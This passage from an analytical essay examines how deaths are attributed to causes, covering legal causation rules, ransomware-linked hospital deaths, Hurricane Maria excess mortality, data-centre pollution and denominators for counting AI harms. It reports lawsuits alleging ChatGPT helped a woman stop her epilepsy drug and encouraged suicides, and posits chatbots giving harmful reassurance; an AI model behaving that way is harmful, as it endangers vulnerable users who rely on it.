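American courts have turned this arithmetic into a rule of thumb. Schachtman Law's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes a ruling on the herbicide Agent Orange, in which Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that a plaintiff must show a probability of more than 50% that the defendant's action caused the injury. If epidemiological studies are the only evidence, they must therefore show that exposure at least doubles the rate of the disease. A federal court in California had applied the same reasoning in 1982 to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.

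Not all courts apply this rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 1999 appeal ruling in the Three Mile Island litigation that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis. The UK Supreme Court discussed a doubles-the-risk test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, but the judges disagreed about it and the decision did not depend on it. Lawyers have continued to refer to the test, according to Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021).

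Courts have good reason to use a 50% threshold when deciding whether one party owes another money, since a defendant should not have to pay for a death it probably did not cause. Weinstein noted that a government agency, by contrast, may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability of harm is very low. An official counting deaths does not need to decide who is liable for them, so there is no obvious reason to apply the court's threshold to the count.

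### Details that distinguish one death from another

The weakest premise is that nothing distinguishes the deaths from one another. Real files contain test results, times and notes, which can greatly change the probability for an individual patient.

How much a detail of a case raises the probability that the attack caused the death depends on how much more common that detail is among deaths the attack caused than among other deaths. With an attributable fraction of 25%, the attack caused one death for every three it did not cause, so a detail must be more than three times as common among the deaths it caused to raise the probability for a patient above 50%. With a fraction of 17.5%, the detail must be nearly five times as common.

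Suppose the detail is a late blood test. If it appears in 60 of the 100 deaths that the attack caused and in 30 of the 300 others, the probability that the attack caused the death of a patient with a late test is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The reviewer therefore attributes all 90 deaths to the attack. This total is close to the true 100 partly by luck, because it includes 30 deaths that the attack did not cause and misses 40 that it did. If the late test appears in 90 of the 300 other deaths instead, the probability falls to 60 out of 150, or 40%, and the count returns to zero. The late test is still useful evidence, but a reviewer who can only answer yes or no has no way to record it.

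Green and colleagues explain that timing supports attribution when an injury quickly follows an exposure and a doctor can rule out the other known causes. They cite a court's example of a cyclist who falls and breaks an arm, where the cause is obvious. When a disease takes a long or unpredictable time to develop and many of its causes are unknown, timing shows little more than that the exposure came first. A very sick patient who dies in the week of an attack is a hard case because the timing fits, but the illness could easily explain the death.

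The attack may also leave reviewers with few records to examine. Jeff Tully, a physician who studied how an attack affected nearby hospitals, told Michigan Public that data on individual patients are scarce partly because attacks can disable the systems that track their care.

### Deaths that came sooner

The argument also depends on what "caused" means. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have happened by a given date without the exposure, from all cases in which the exposure played a part. The second group includes every excess case, but it can also include people whose illness the exposure brought forward, though they would have developed it by that date anyway.

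They give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with 18 expected without the exposure. The excess is 6, or 25% of the cases. The radiation may have given 6 men leukaemia and had no effect on the other 18, or it may have made leukaemia appear five years earlier in everyone who was going to get it, in which case it harmed all 24. The number of cases after 20 years is the same either way. A larger study would not show which happened, because the answer depends on how radiation leads to leukaemia.

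The attributable fraction is therefore a minimum for the share of cases in which the exposure played a part. In another of their examples, an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone it reaches. With the lifespans they assume, the death rate exactly doubles, so the usual formula gives an attributable fraction of 50%, even though the exposure hastened every death.

In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) says that treating the two quantities as the same is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and complains that the error has entered precedents and legislation. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies that these objections are "potentially true" but that the burden of proof remains on whoever makes the claim. Where there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people differently, researchers can study that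 subgroup.

That reply answers the question of who should win a lawsuit when the biology is unknown, but it does not help much with counting, where nobody has a burden of proof and an unknown number should stay unknown. The ransomware study's 70 extra deaths exclude patients who would have died in the hospital anyway but died days sooner because of the attack. They may also include patients who merely missed a transfer to a hospice.

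### Düsseldorf, Springhill and Synnovis

The answer depends heavily on the standard and on the patient, as three hospital cases show. In September 2020, news outlets reported what they called the first death from ransomware. A hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, had turned away an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm because of a ransomware attack. It was the nearest hospital, and she died on the way to another. Two months later, *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020) corrected the story in a Fortune newsletter that had repeated it.

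The correction followed an investigation in which German prosecutors ordered an autopsy, consulted doctors and reconstructed events minute by minute. Vumetric's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020), which draws on a Wired article, reports that the prosecutor, Hartmann, concluded the patient was so ill that she would have died whichever hospital admitted her. The original post on Schneier on Security, a computer security blog, also quotes Wired on the legal test. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the attack made her die earlier, even if only by a few hours, and nobody could prove it.

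That legal test is closer to Greenland and Robins' wider category than to an excess death. Someone who dies at noon instead of four o'clock counts under the test but does not change the number of deaths that day. The patient's death met neither standard. Hartmann concluded that she would not have survived, while the claim that she died sooner was unproven. He expected that an attack could be decisive for a patient with a slightly less severe condition. That is plausible, but the patients most exposed to a delay in emergency care are often those whose illness is the best alternative explanation for their deaths.

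The death of Nicko Silar is much easier to connect to an attack. She was born in July 2019 at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, during a ransomware attack, and later died. Her mother's lawsuit says she was born with brain injuries. According to HIPAA Journal, the suit alleges that distracted staff missed tests that would have shown the umbilical cord around her neck, and that a device for locating medical staff was out of order. It also alleges that the mother would have gone elsewhere if the hospital had told her about the attack.

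The attack also left fewer people watching the babies' heartbeat monitors. Schneier on Security's *A Death Due to Ransomware* quotes texts, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which the obstetrician told the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean section if she had seen the readout. "This was preventable," she wrote. Few hospital files contain such a direct statement of what would have happened otherwise. The statement is strong evidence, though the obstetrician's own conduct was in question.

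AP's *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital* reports that the hospital said any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack, and that the doctor denied harming the baby. Even if the hospital was right about the doctor, the attack could still have been a cause. Greenland and Robins make this point about lung cancers that would not have occurred without both smoking and asbestos. Each is fully a cause of those cancers, so the fractions of cases attributed to the two can add up to more than 100%. How to divide liability between such causes is a legal question.

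The parties reached a settlement in April 2024. This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* reports that the mother later asked the court to enforce it, saying the hospital had not paid. A settlement ends a dispute without a finding on cause, so a count of deaths based only on court findings would not include this one.

In the third case, a hospital trust did say that a cyberattack had contributed to a patient's death. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in London. By late September, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident clinical impact in south east London* (2024). King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust made the statement about the death in June 2025. Claims Journal (2025) describes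 this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed such a link.

The trust found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. "Contributed to" is a looser standard than "more likely than not caused". It does not require the trust to say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time, or how much the delay mattered compared with the other factors. A reviewer using this standard can record a death that the 50% rule would exclude, but could also record deaths that would have happened anyway. A count of contributions may therefore be higher or lower than the number of excess deaths.

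The death may also have come to light only because it was unexpected. The trust told Infosecurity Magazine (*Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*) that the patient had "died unexpectedly" and that a detailed review is standard practice in such cases. If a late blood test had hastened the death of a frail patient who was already expected to die, there might have been no such review. Cyber Daily reports that the local health authority recorded 170 patients as harmed by the attack, most of them at the "low harm" level. That count covers only recorded harm and doesn't show how many other patients the attack harmed.

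### Lawsuits over chatbots

Chatbots differ from hospitals under attack in that a conversation leaves a dated, word-for-word record of what the user wrote and what the chatbot replied. Families who sue over a death can therefore point to details that are missing from most hospital files.

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her fatal medical advice about her seizure medication (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026). The suit alleges that the chatbot designed a schedule for coming off the drug (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and that she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court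 has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

Attributing a death to a chatbot requires two causal links. The first is between stopping the drug and the death, which doctors can assess much as they would if no chatbot were involved. The second is between the chatbot and the patient's decision to stop. This link looks strong if a transcript shows the patient asking whether to stop, receiving a tapering schedule and reporting each reduction as she makes it. Even then, a defendant could accept the transcript as accurate and argue that she had already decided to stop and would have found a schedule elsewhere. What she would have done if the chatbot had refused can only be inferred.

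That inference is harder in suicide cases, because suicide has many causes and people already in distress often seek out conversation. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the suit as the latest of several accusing the company of failing to deal with dangerous conversations. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

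CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The daughter's use of ChatGPT that night is weak evidence by itself. Suppose one adult in ten uses a chatbot on any given evening. Even if chatbots have no effect on suicide, about one in ten adults who die by suicide will have used one on their last evening, and more if distressed people use them more. The chatbot's replies are better evidence, because replies that dissuade a user from calling a relative should be much more common in deaths the chatbot helped to cause than in other deaths.

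Even if all these suits are justified, they cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. A conversation that persuades someone to stay alive produces no lawsuit. If a chatbot contributed to 50 deaths and prevented 60, a perfect review of the deaths would attribute 50 to it, but there would be 10 fewer suicides in total than without the chatbot. The 50 deaths would still matter to a court and to the families, and they would be a good reason to change the product.

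Transcripts are also less useful when the harm is diffuse. Suppose a chatbot gives reassuring answers about chest pain that lead slightly more users to wait until morning. Each transcript might look reasonable, and most of the users who died after waiting might have waited anyway. As with the 400 hospital files, a reviewer would then have no evidence that raises the probability that the chatbot caused any particular death above 50%.

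### Automated denials of care

When a program refuses to pay for medical treatment, the record includes a named patient, a date and a decision, so the case is easier to find than that of a patient whom a hospital's software ranked slightly too low. But there may be no conversation in which the patient explains what she would do if the answer were different, and the decision does not show whether a human would have approved the claim.

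To attribute a death to the program, a reviewer has to establish that a human would have approved the treatment and that the treatment would have kept the patient alive. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 patients who died after a denial, a human would have approved 70% of the claims, and the treatment would have saved 70% of the patients whose claims were approved. Each step is more likely than not. The probability that both hold is:

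0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The program therefore caused 490 of the 1,000 deaths. If the files contain nothing to distinguish those patients from the other 510, a reviewer who applies the more-likely-than-not standard to each death will attribute none of them to the program.

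## Excess harm: observed outcomes minus expected outcomes

An estimate of excess harm does not require anyone to decide what killed a particular person. It takes the number of bad outcomes that happened, whatever their cause, and subtracts the number that would have happened anyway:

excess = observed − expected

The observed number can come straight from a register of deaths. The expected number is harder, because it is an estimate of how many people would have died otherwise. The crudest estimate is the count for the same months of the previous year, which misleads if that year was unusual. Analysts therefore prefer to use several years and correct for any trend, since an average of past years is too high if death rates have been falling. They compare winter with winter, because more people tend to die then. They also allow for changes in the population, since deaths should fall if residents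 leave and rise if the population gets older.

Small errors in the expected number become large errors in the excess. If 10,000 people die and an analyst expected 9,500 deaths, the excess is 500. If the right expectation was 9,700, only 2% higher, the excess is 300.

### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and by early December the official death count stood at 64. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) explains that the island's forensic institute had to confirm every death, so either the body had to be taken to San Juan or an examiner had to travel to it. According to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, the rules also covered only direct deaths, such as those from collapsing buildings, flying debris and drowning. They left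 out indirect deaths, such as those caused by power cuts. Households went without electricity for an average of 84 days before the end of the year, and almost one in ten reported problems with breathing equipment that needed power.

Staff at the death registry noticed that many more people were dying than the usual 75 or so a day, but hardly any of the death certificates they checked mentioned the hurricane. Some doctors told the university's interviewers that they were reluctant to link deaths to the hurricane because the judgment was subjective and might expose them to liability.

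Puerto Rico's governor commissioned the university to estimate the toll from the register instead. The researchers fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season, population and how poor each municipality was. They then used the model to project how many people would have died in the following months if there had been no storm.

| Period | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Excess | 95% confidence interval |
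|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2017 | 5,921 | 4,650 | 1,271 | 1,154 to 1,383 |
| September–December 2017 | 11,375 | 9,277 | 2,098 | 1,872 to 2,315 |
| September 2017–February 2018 | 16,608 | 13,633 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports that the governor raised the official toll from 64 to 2,975. The new toll may still be incomplete, because the excess had not faded when the study period ended. Subtracting each row of the table from the next gives 827 excess deaths in November and December and 877 in January and February. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the higher risk of death lasted longest in the poorest areas.

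The population figure is the most contestable part of the estimate. About 8% of residents had left the island by mid-February, and an analyst who ignores their departure overestimates expected deaths and so underestimates the excess. The university modelled the population with and without these departures, and put forward the estimate that allowed for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the university had publicised only the larger result, and argued for a toll of about 1,100.

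It is right in principle to adjust for people who left, but the result then depends on their ages. In the survey by Kishore and colleagues, the median age of people who had left and not returned was 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. Young adults rarely die, so their departure lowers the expected number of deaths by much less than 8%. If the model removed too many older people, 2,975 is too high. Each 1% error in the expected number shifts the excess by 136 deaths, and the published interval extends above and below the estimate by only about 2% of expected deaths.

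### Why a survey found 4,645

Kishore and colleagues could not use the register, because the government had stopped sharing mortality data and refused their request. Instead, in January and February 2018, they visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died the year before. Of 9,522 people, 38 had died between the storm and the end of December. At the official death rate for the same period of 2016, about 23 would have died. The excess in the sample was therefore about 15 deaths, each representing roughly 320 on the whole island. The unrounded figures give an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

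The same arithmetic explains why the confidence interval is so wide, from 793 to 8,498. A count of 38 typically varies by chance by about 6, its square root. If we allow for twice that in each direction, the excess in the sample could be anywhere from about 3 to 27 deaths. Every survey multiplies its sample in this way, so the Cato Institute's objection that 15 deaths can't plausibly be multiplied into 4,645 is weaker than an objection to quoting 4,645 without the interval.

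The interval does not account for other errors. The survey missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because nobody was left in the household to respond. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this and for household size, their estimate rose to 5,740. But the people in the sample were older than the island's population, which would push the estimated death rate up.

The households also reported surprisingly few deaths from earlier in 2017. They reported 18 before the storm, when about 55 would be normal for that many people at an annual rate of 8 per 1,000. Some households may have failed to mention deaths or broken up after a death. The estimate is too low if that also happened after the storm, and too high if respondents remembered some earlier deaths as happening after it.

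The survey's estimate of 4,645 and the register study's 2,975 are not directly comparable, because the survey stopped at the end of December and the register study continued through February. For September to December, the register estimate is 2,098, well inside the survey's interval. The register estimate is much more precise because it uses every recorded death instead of a sample, and seven years of history instead of one. It also agrees with two simpler calculations from late 2017, cited by Kishore and colleagues, which put the excess for September and October at 1,052 and 1,218. The register study's later figure for those months was 1,271.

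The World Health Organization used the same subtraction to estimate about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Countries had reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease in that period. The excess includes undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other illnesses that overwhelmed hospitals could not treat. Lockdowns also prevented some deaths, for instance from flu, which lowers the total. The total therefore measures the effect of the whole pandemic, including the response to it, rather than the number of people the virus killed.

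### Which AI harms could show up as an excess

The register estimate for Maria was possible because Puerto Rico recorded nearly every death, even when the certificate gave the wrong cause, because the storm had a known date, and because deaths rose 22% above expectation over six months, far more than they normally vary. The margin of error was still around 320 deaths either way, so this method would not have detected the storm's effect if it had killed only the 64 people in the official count. Counting individual cases works better for a small number of deaths with an obvious cause, while an excess estimate works better for a large number of deaths without an obvious cause.

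Many suspected harms from AI can't be measured this way because they are not fully recorded. Countries record deaths and, less reliably, suicides, but nobody keeps a complete list of people who have become dependent on a chatbot or whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan. The face-identification service ID.me had a clear start date, and the number of people receiving benefits then fell sharply, but the records did not show how many of those who dropped out had a genuine claim.

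ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, but chatbot use spread over several years, while the economy, health care and other technology also changed. An analyst can project expected suicides from pre-2022 data, but the projection becomes less reliable every year, and a gap between it and the actual number could have many explanations.

Hospital software often has both a start date and good records, but the excess harm can be too small to distinguish from chance. In the invented hospitals described earlier, 220 patients died when 200 deaths were expected. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 200 by up to 28 in either direction, so the 20 extra deaths could be due to chance. Nationally, a few hundred extra deaths a year would be undetectable among the roughly three million in the United States.

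### Pollution from a data centre near Memphis

One AI-related harm does meet all three requirements, although it is a rise in pollution rather than deaths. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre gets its power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, Tennessee. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and the fleet grew rapidly the following spring.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that turbines help to produce. It compared the level within 5 kilometres of the site with the level 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared that gap with the gap on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the gap widened by an amount equal to about half the earlier nitrogen dioxide level near the site. No other rise among 656 American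 urban locations was as far outside the normal range in any year since 2020.

There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the extra pollution. The gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, before the turbines arrived, and it grew as the operator added capacity. The extra pollution also extended downwind, and two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. The satellites detected it even though the nearest recently active official monitor for the gas was 25 kilometres away.

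Qiang and colleagues also estimate, from simulations rather than an observed excess of deaths, that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. They estimated emissions from the turbines' models and running times, simulated how those emissions turn into fine particles and drift across the country, and then calculated how many people the particles would kill.

### How to calculate deaths that nobody can observe

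The last step uses a dose-response curve, which gives the rise in death rates for each increase in exposure. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, sets out the usual formula for fine particles:

extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − 1 ÷ e^(β × added pollution))

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how steeply the death rate rises with pollution. Researchers estimate β by following large groups of people in more and less polluted places for many years.

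Suppose data centres add 0.05 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic metre of air in a city of a million people, where 10,000 die each year. The formula gives 3.2 extra deaths a year with a β of 0.0064 and 5.7 with a β of 0.0113, the low and high values used in *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Death records could not confirm either estimate, because the number of deaths in such a city commonly varies by 100 or more from one year to the next.

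In the 2026 revision of their paper, Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres caused 433 deaths in 2023 and will cause between 705 and 1,262 in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses different models and estimates 513 deaths from fine particles and 137 from ozone in 2023. Muller estimates $4.6 billion of air pollution damage in 2025, counting only deaths and valuing each at about $10 million, which implies roughly 460 deaths.

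These three estimates of deaths are fairly close, but they are not independent. All of them rely on earlier research into how deadly pollution is, so if that research is wrong, they will all be wrong. The stated margins of error are also too narrow. Chen and colleagues give an interval of 469 to 557 for fine particles alone, while Han and colleagues estimate 401 for grid electricity, including ozone.

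One reason for the gap may be the counterfactual. Han and colleagues divide pollution in proportion to electricity use, so if data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, they are assigned 5% of the pollution from its power plants. That is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but it doesn't estimate how much pollution there would be without the data centres. If they closed, grid operators would turn down particular plants rather than every plant by 5%. Chen and colleagues simulated those decisions and found that mostly fossil fuel plants supply the data centres' demand.

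Most of these deaths should not count as harm from AI. Muller cites an estimate that AI uses about 15% of data centres' energy, which would make it responsible for about 70 of the 460 deaths in 2025. AI's share is probably rising, but nobody knows it precisely. Cryptocurrency mining alone used about 20% of the electricity in Muller's data.

### What the critics dispute

The first version of the paper by Han and colleagues drew wide attention in December 2024 with a projected health cost of more than $20 billion a year. The paper assumed that backup diesel generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. This is somewhat high, since Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of their permitted amount in 2023, mostly during maintenance. Mytton argued in *Overestimating data center public health costs* that the paper exaggerated generator use 30-fold, but that argument misreads the assumption as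 generators running for 10% of the year, or about 36 days. Permits allow far less than a year of continuous running. The 10% assumption also has little effect on the total, because generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths.

In *A crash course on US air pollution*, Masley makes the better point that readers can easily mistake the result for a large national problem. By the figures he uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year. Data centres' 433 deaths would be about 0.5% of that, and even the highest projection for 2028 would be 1.5%. Han and colleagues themselves call the national effect modest, and say that their figures are modelled estimates, not observed outcomes. They and Masley agree that the local effects can be serious. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average.

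Confidence in the modelled deaths depends mainly on the dose-response curve. Qiang and colleagues' estimate for Southaven rises from 4.4 deaths a year to about 8.5 with a curve from a more recent study. The estimate also leaves out ozone, particles that come directly from the turbines and illnesses from breathing nitrogen dioxide, so the full toll could be higher still. Satellite readings support the claim that the turbines pollute, but they can't confirm the death estimate, because the modelled deaths come from particles that form hours later and half of those deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away.

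There is good evidence, including from observed deaths, that fine particles kill people. *The Mortality and Medical Costs of Air Pollution* (Deryugina, Heutel and colleagues, 2019) linked daily pollution to Medicare death records from 1999 to 2013. It used changes in wind direction, which change pollution levels for reasons unrelated to how ill the residents are. It is still uncertain whether the relationship holds for additions of a few hundredths of a microgram. The national estimates depend on the US Environmental Protection Agency's assumption that there is no safe level.

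The same research shows why a death count can be a poor measure of the loss. The average person on Medicare could expect to live another 11.4 years. For those who died within the year, predicted remaining life was about eight years based on age and sex, and about five when the prediction also used their medical history. Multiplying pollution deaths by 11.4 years would probably overstate the years of life lost, because the people who die tend to be frailer than average.

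### Harm minus benefit

The chatbot in the earlier example contributed to 50 deaths and prevented 60, so its gross harm is 50 deaths and its net effect is 10 fewer deaths. An excess measures only the net effect, so the death register would show no excess deaths from the chatbot.

Modelled pollution deaths are a gross count, which doesn't subtract lives that AI saves. The formula multiplies exposure by a positive risk, so it can only add deaths. If an AI diagnosis saves a patient, a death register records one fewer death, so even a perfect register might not show the extra deaths that Han and colleagues calculate.

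The net figure is the right one for choosing between using a system as it is and not using it at all. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent the 50 deaths but lead to 60 others. Finding faults and compensating victims require the gross figure. A repaired version might prevent the 60 deaths without causing the 50, and compared with that version, all 50 are excess deaths. The same distinction applies when a driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers hits somebody a human would have avoided.

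A net benefit can also hide a group that is worse off. Suppose a hospital program changes the risk of death for two groups of patients:

| | Patients | Deaths without the program | Deaths with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 | −90 |
| Minority | 10,000 | 200 | 250 | +50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | −40 |

Total deaths fall by 2% while the minority's death rate rises by a quarter. Members of the minority face a higher risk from the start, so they would have good reason to refuse the program. This greatly weakens the defence that the program prevents more deaths than it causes and that any medical treatment harms some patients. That defence is strong when nobody can tell beforehand who will be harmed, because each patient then faces a lower risk and has a reason to accept it.

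The same objection applies when the benefit is money, because the people who gain may not be the people who breathe the pollution. Muller calculates that if AI raises US economic output by 0.5%, the damage from AI's electricity use, including climate damage, amounts to 2.4% of the gain. Around the Southaven turbines, about 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Three-quarters of them are Black, 27% live in poverty, and about two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi.

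Calculating the excess separately for each group would expose the problem in the table if the records include each person's group, but it would not reveal all the gross harm. The 90 fewer deaths in the majority could mean that the program saved 90 people and harmed nobody, or that it saved 140 and killed 50. The register would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about individual patients.

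## Exposure, denominators and what usage logs show

The invented hospital table gives the number of patients and deaths in each group, so a reader can calculate death rates. Most lists of harm from real AI systems omit the denominator, which is the number of people who could have been harmed, or the number of uses or miles in which the harm could have happened.

Without a denominator, a rising count is hard to interpret, because the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

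reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that a system led to 10 reports of harm last year and 20 this year. Each of the lower four rows of this table would produce the increase:

| | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| This year: more use | 20 | 10 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
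| This year: more danger | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| This year: more reporting | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| This year: a mixture | 40 | 4 | 160 | 12.5% | 20 |

A recall might be the right response if a system has become more dangerous, but it would make little sense if only the reporting has improved. In the last row, harm per use has fallen by 60%, but total harm has risen by 60%.

Even when data exist, somebody has to choose the denominator for a harm rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three candidates for hospital AI: every output the software produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose AI contributes to 10 injuries in a year at a hospital with 5 million outputs, 100,000 such decisions and 20,000 such encounters. The rate is then 1 in 500,000 outputs, 1 in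 10,000 decisions or 1 in 2,000 encounters. A vendor would presumably prefer the rate per output, although most outputs run in the background and affect nobody.

Hospitals could count AI-informed decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most records do not. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, because neither employers nor vendors have to report them.

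### People who are exposed without using AI

Using the number of users as the denominator leaves out people who are exposed to AI systems without choosing to use them. Parikh and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the pollution in the air that everyone in a place shares, while personal exposure is what one person breathes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system, for example by asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms that other people and institutions use, whatever the individual chooses.

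Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still be exposed to AI through an insurer that uses software to decide her claims, or an emergency department that uses an algorithm to set the order in which patients are seen. Benefit claimants who had to pass ID.me's face check had this kind of ambient exposure, though few would have called themselves AI users. Many people with ambient exposure do not know about it.

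A study that compares chatbot users with non-users will miss harm that other AI systems do to both groups, because it treats non-users as unexposed. Suppose 2% of people would develop some illness in a world without AI. Algorithms in hospitals and insurance companies raise everybody's risk to 2.5%, and using a chatbot raises it further to 3%. The study would find a relative risk of 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 for chatbot users. Compared with a world without AI, the relative risk is 1.5 for users and 1.25 for non-users.

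One person's use can also change what other people encounter. For example, a recommendation algorithm that learns from a teenager's behaviour may show her friends different posts. Studies of ambient exposure therefore need to compare places or institutions that use an algorithm with those that do not, while studies of personal exposure need to measure what each individual does.

Personal exposure is hard to measure too, because "uses AI" covers very different things. Parikh and colleagues propose recording what access people have, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. In the American survey they analyse, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, although these figures come from small samples. A company can also update a chatbot overnight, so someone who uses it for an hour a day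 all year may not have the same exposure in December as in January.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred. Someone scrolling through health videos chooses to watch them, but an algorithm selects which ones appear.

### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method that uses public data to separate growth in harm from growth in use. It starts with a question in a fixed form: among a given group with a given opportunity to come to harm, how many harmful events happen per year? They call the form SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Its main benefit is that an analyst has to specify a denominator to fill it in.

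The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. The method sorts evidence into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as with official crash filings.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

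Confidence in the final answer can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per exposure has risen. The directions of the two trends give four possible trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

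The label "mitigating" can sound too reassuring. The mixture in the first table would qualify as mitigating, although total harm rose by 60%. Mengesha and colleagues warn readers never to look at the label without the estimates behind it.

The argument for studying trends is that a constant bias cancels out. If a database includes 1% of cases in each of two years, the ratio between the two counts is still correct. But if a famous lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases and the share included rises to 2% in the second year, the count doubles even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

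In three of the paper's five worked cases, the data are not sufficient to give an answer. One of these is wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error, a clear case of ambient exposure. Civil liberties lawyers have documented about two such arrests a year, while federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over roughly five years. State and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts them. The number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

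### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case in the paper by Mengesha and colleagues concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare 2024 with 2025 by the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, and estimate how many harms each matching entry described. The model found two matches in 2024, each an individual suicide, and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

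Nearly all of that increase comes from two of the 12 entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. The other ten are six cases involving individuals, three reports of safety tests, and a warning from the American Psychological Association about the companion service Character.AI.

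The OpenAI entry does not belong in a count of harms. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has had an opportunity to receive a harmful reply, which is exposure under the paper's own question, so that user should be counted in the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues say their lower-bound estimates from the databases are individually unrepresentative but agree in direction with their main estimate.

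A second database, run by the OECD, had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Recorded harm therefore grew fourfold, tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the database and how the researchers cleaned the data.

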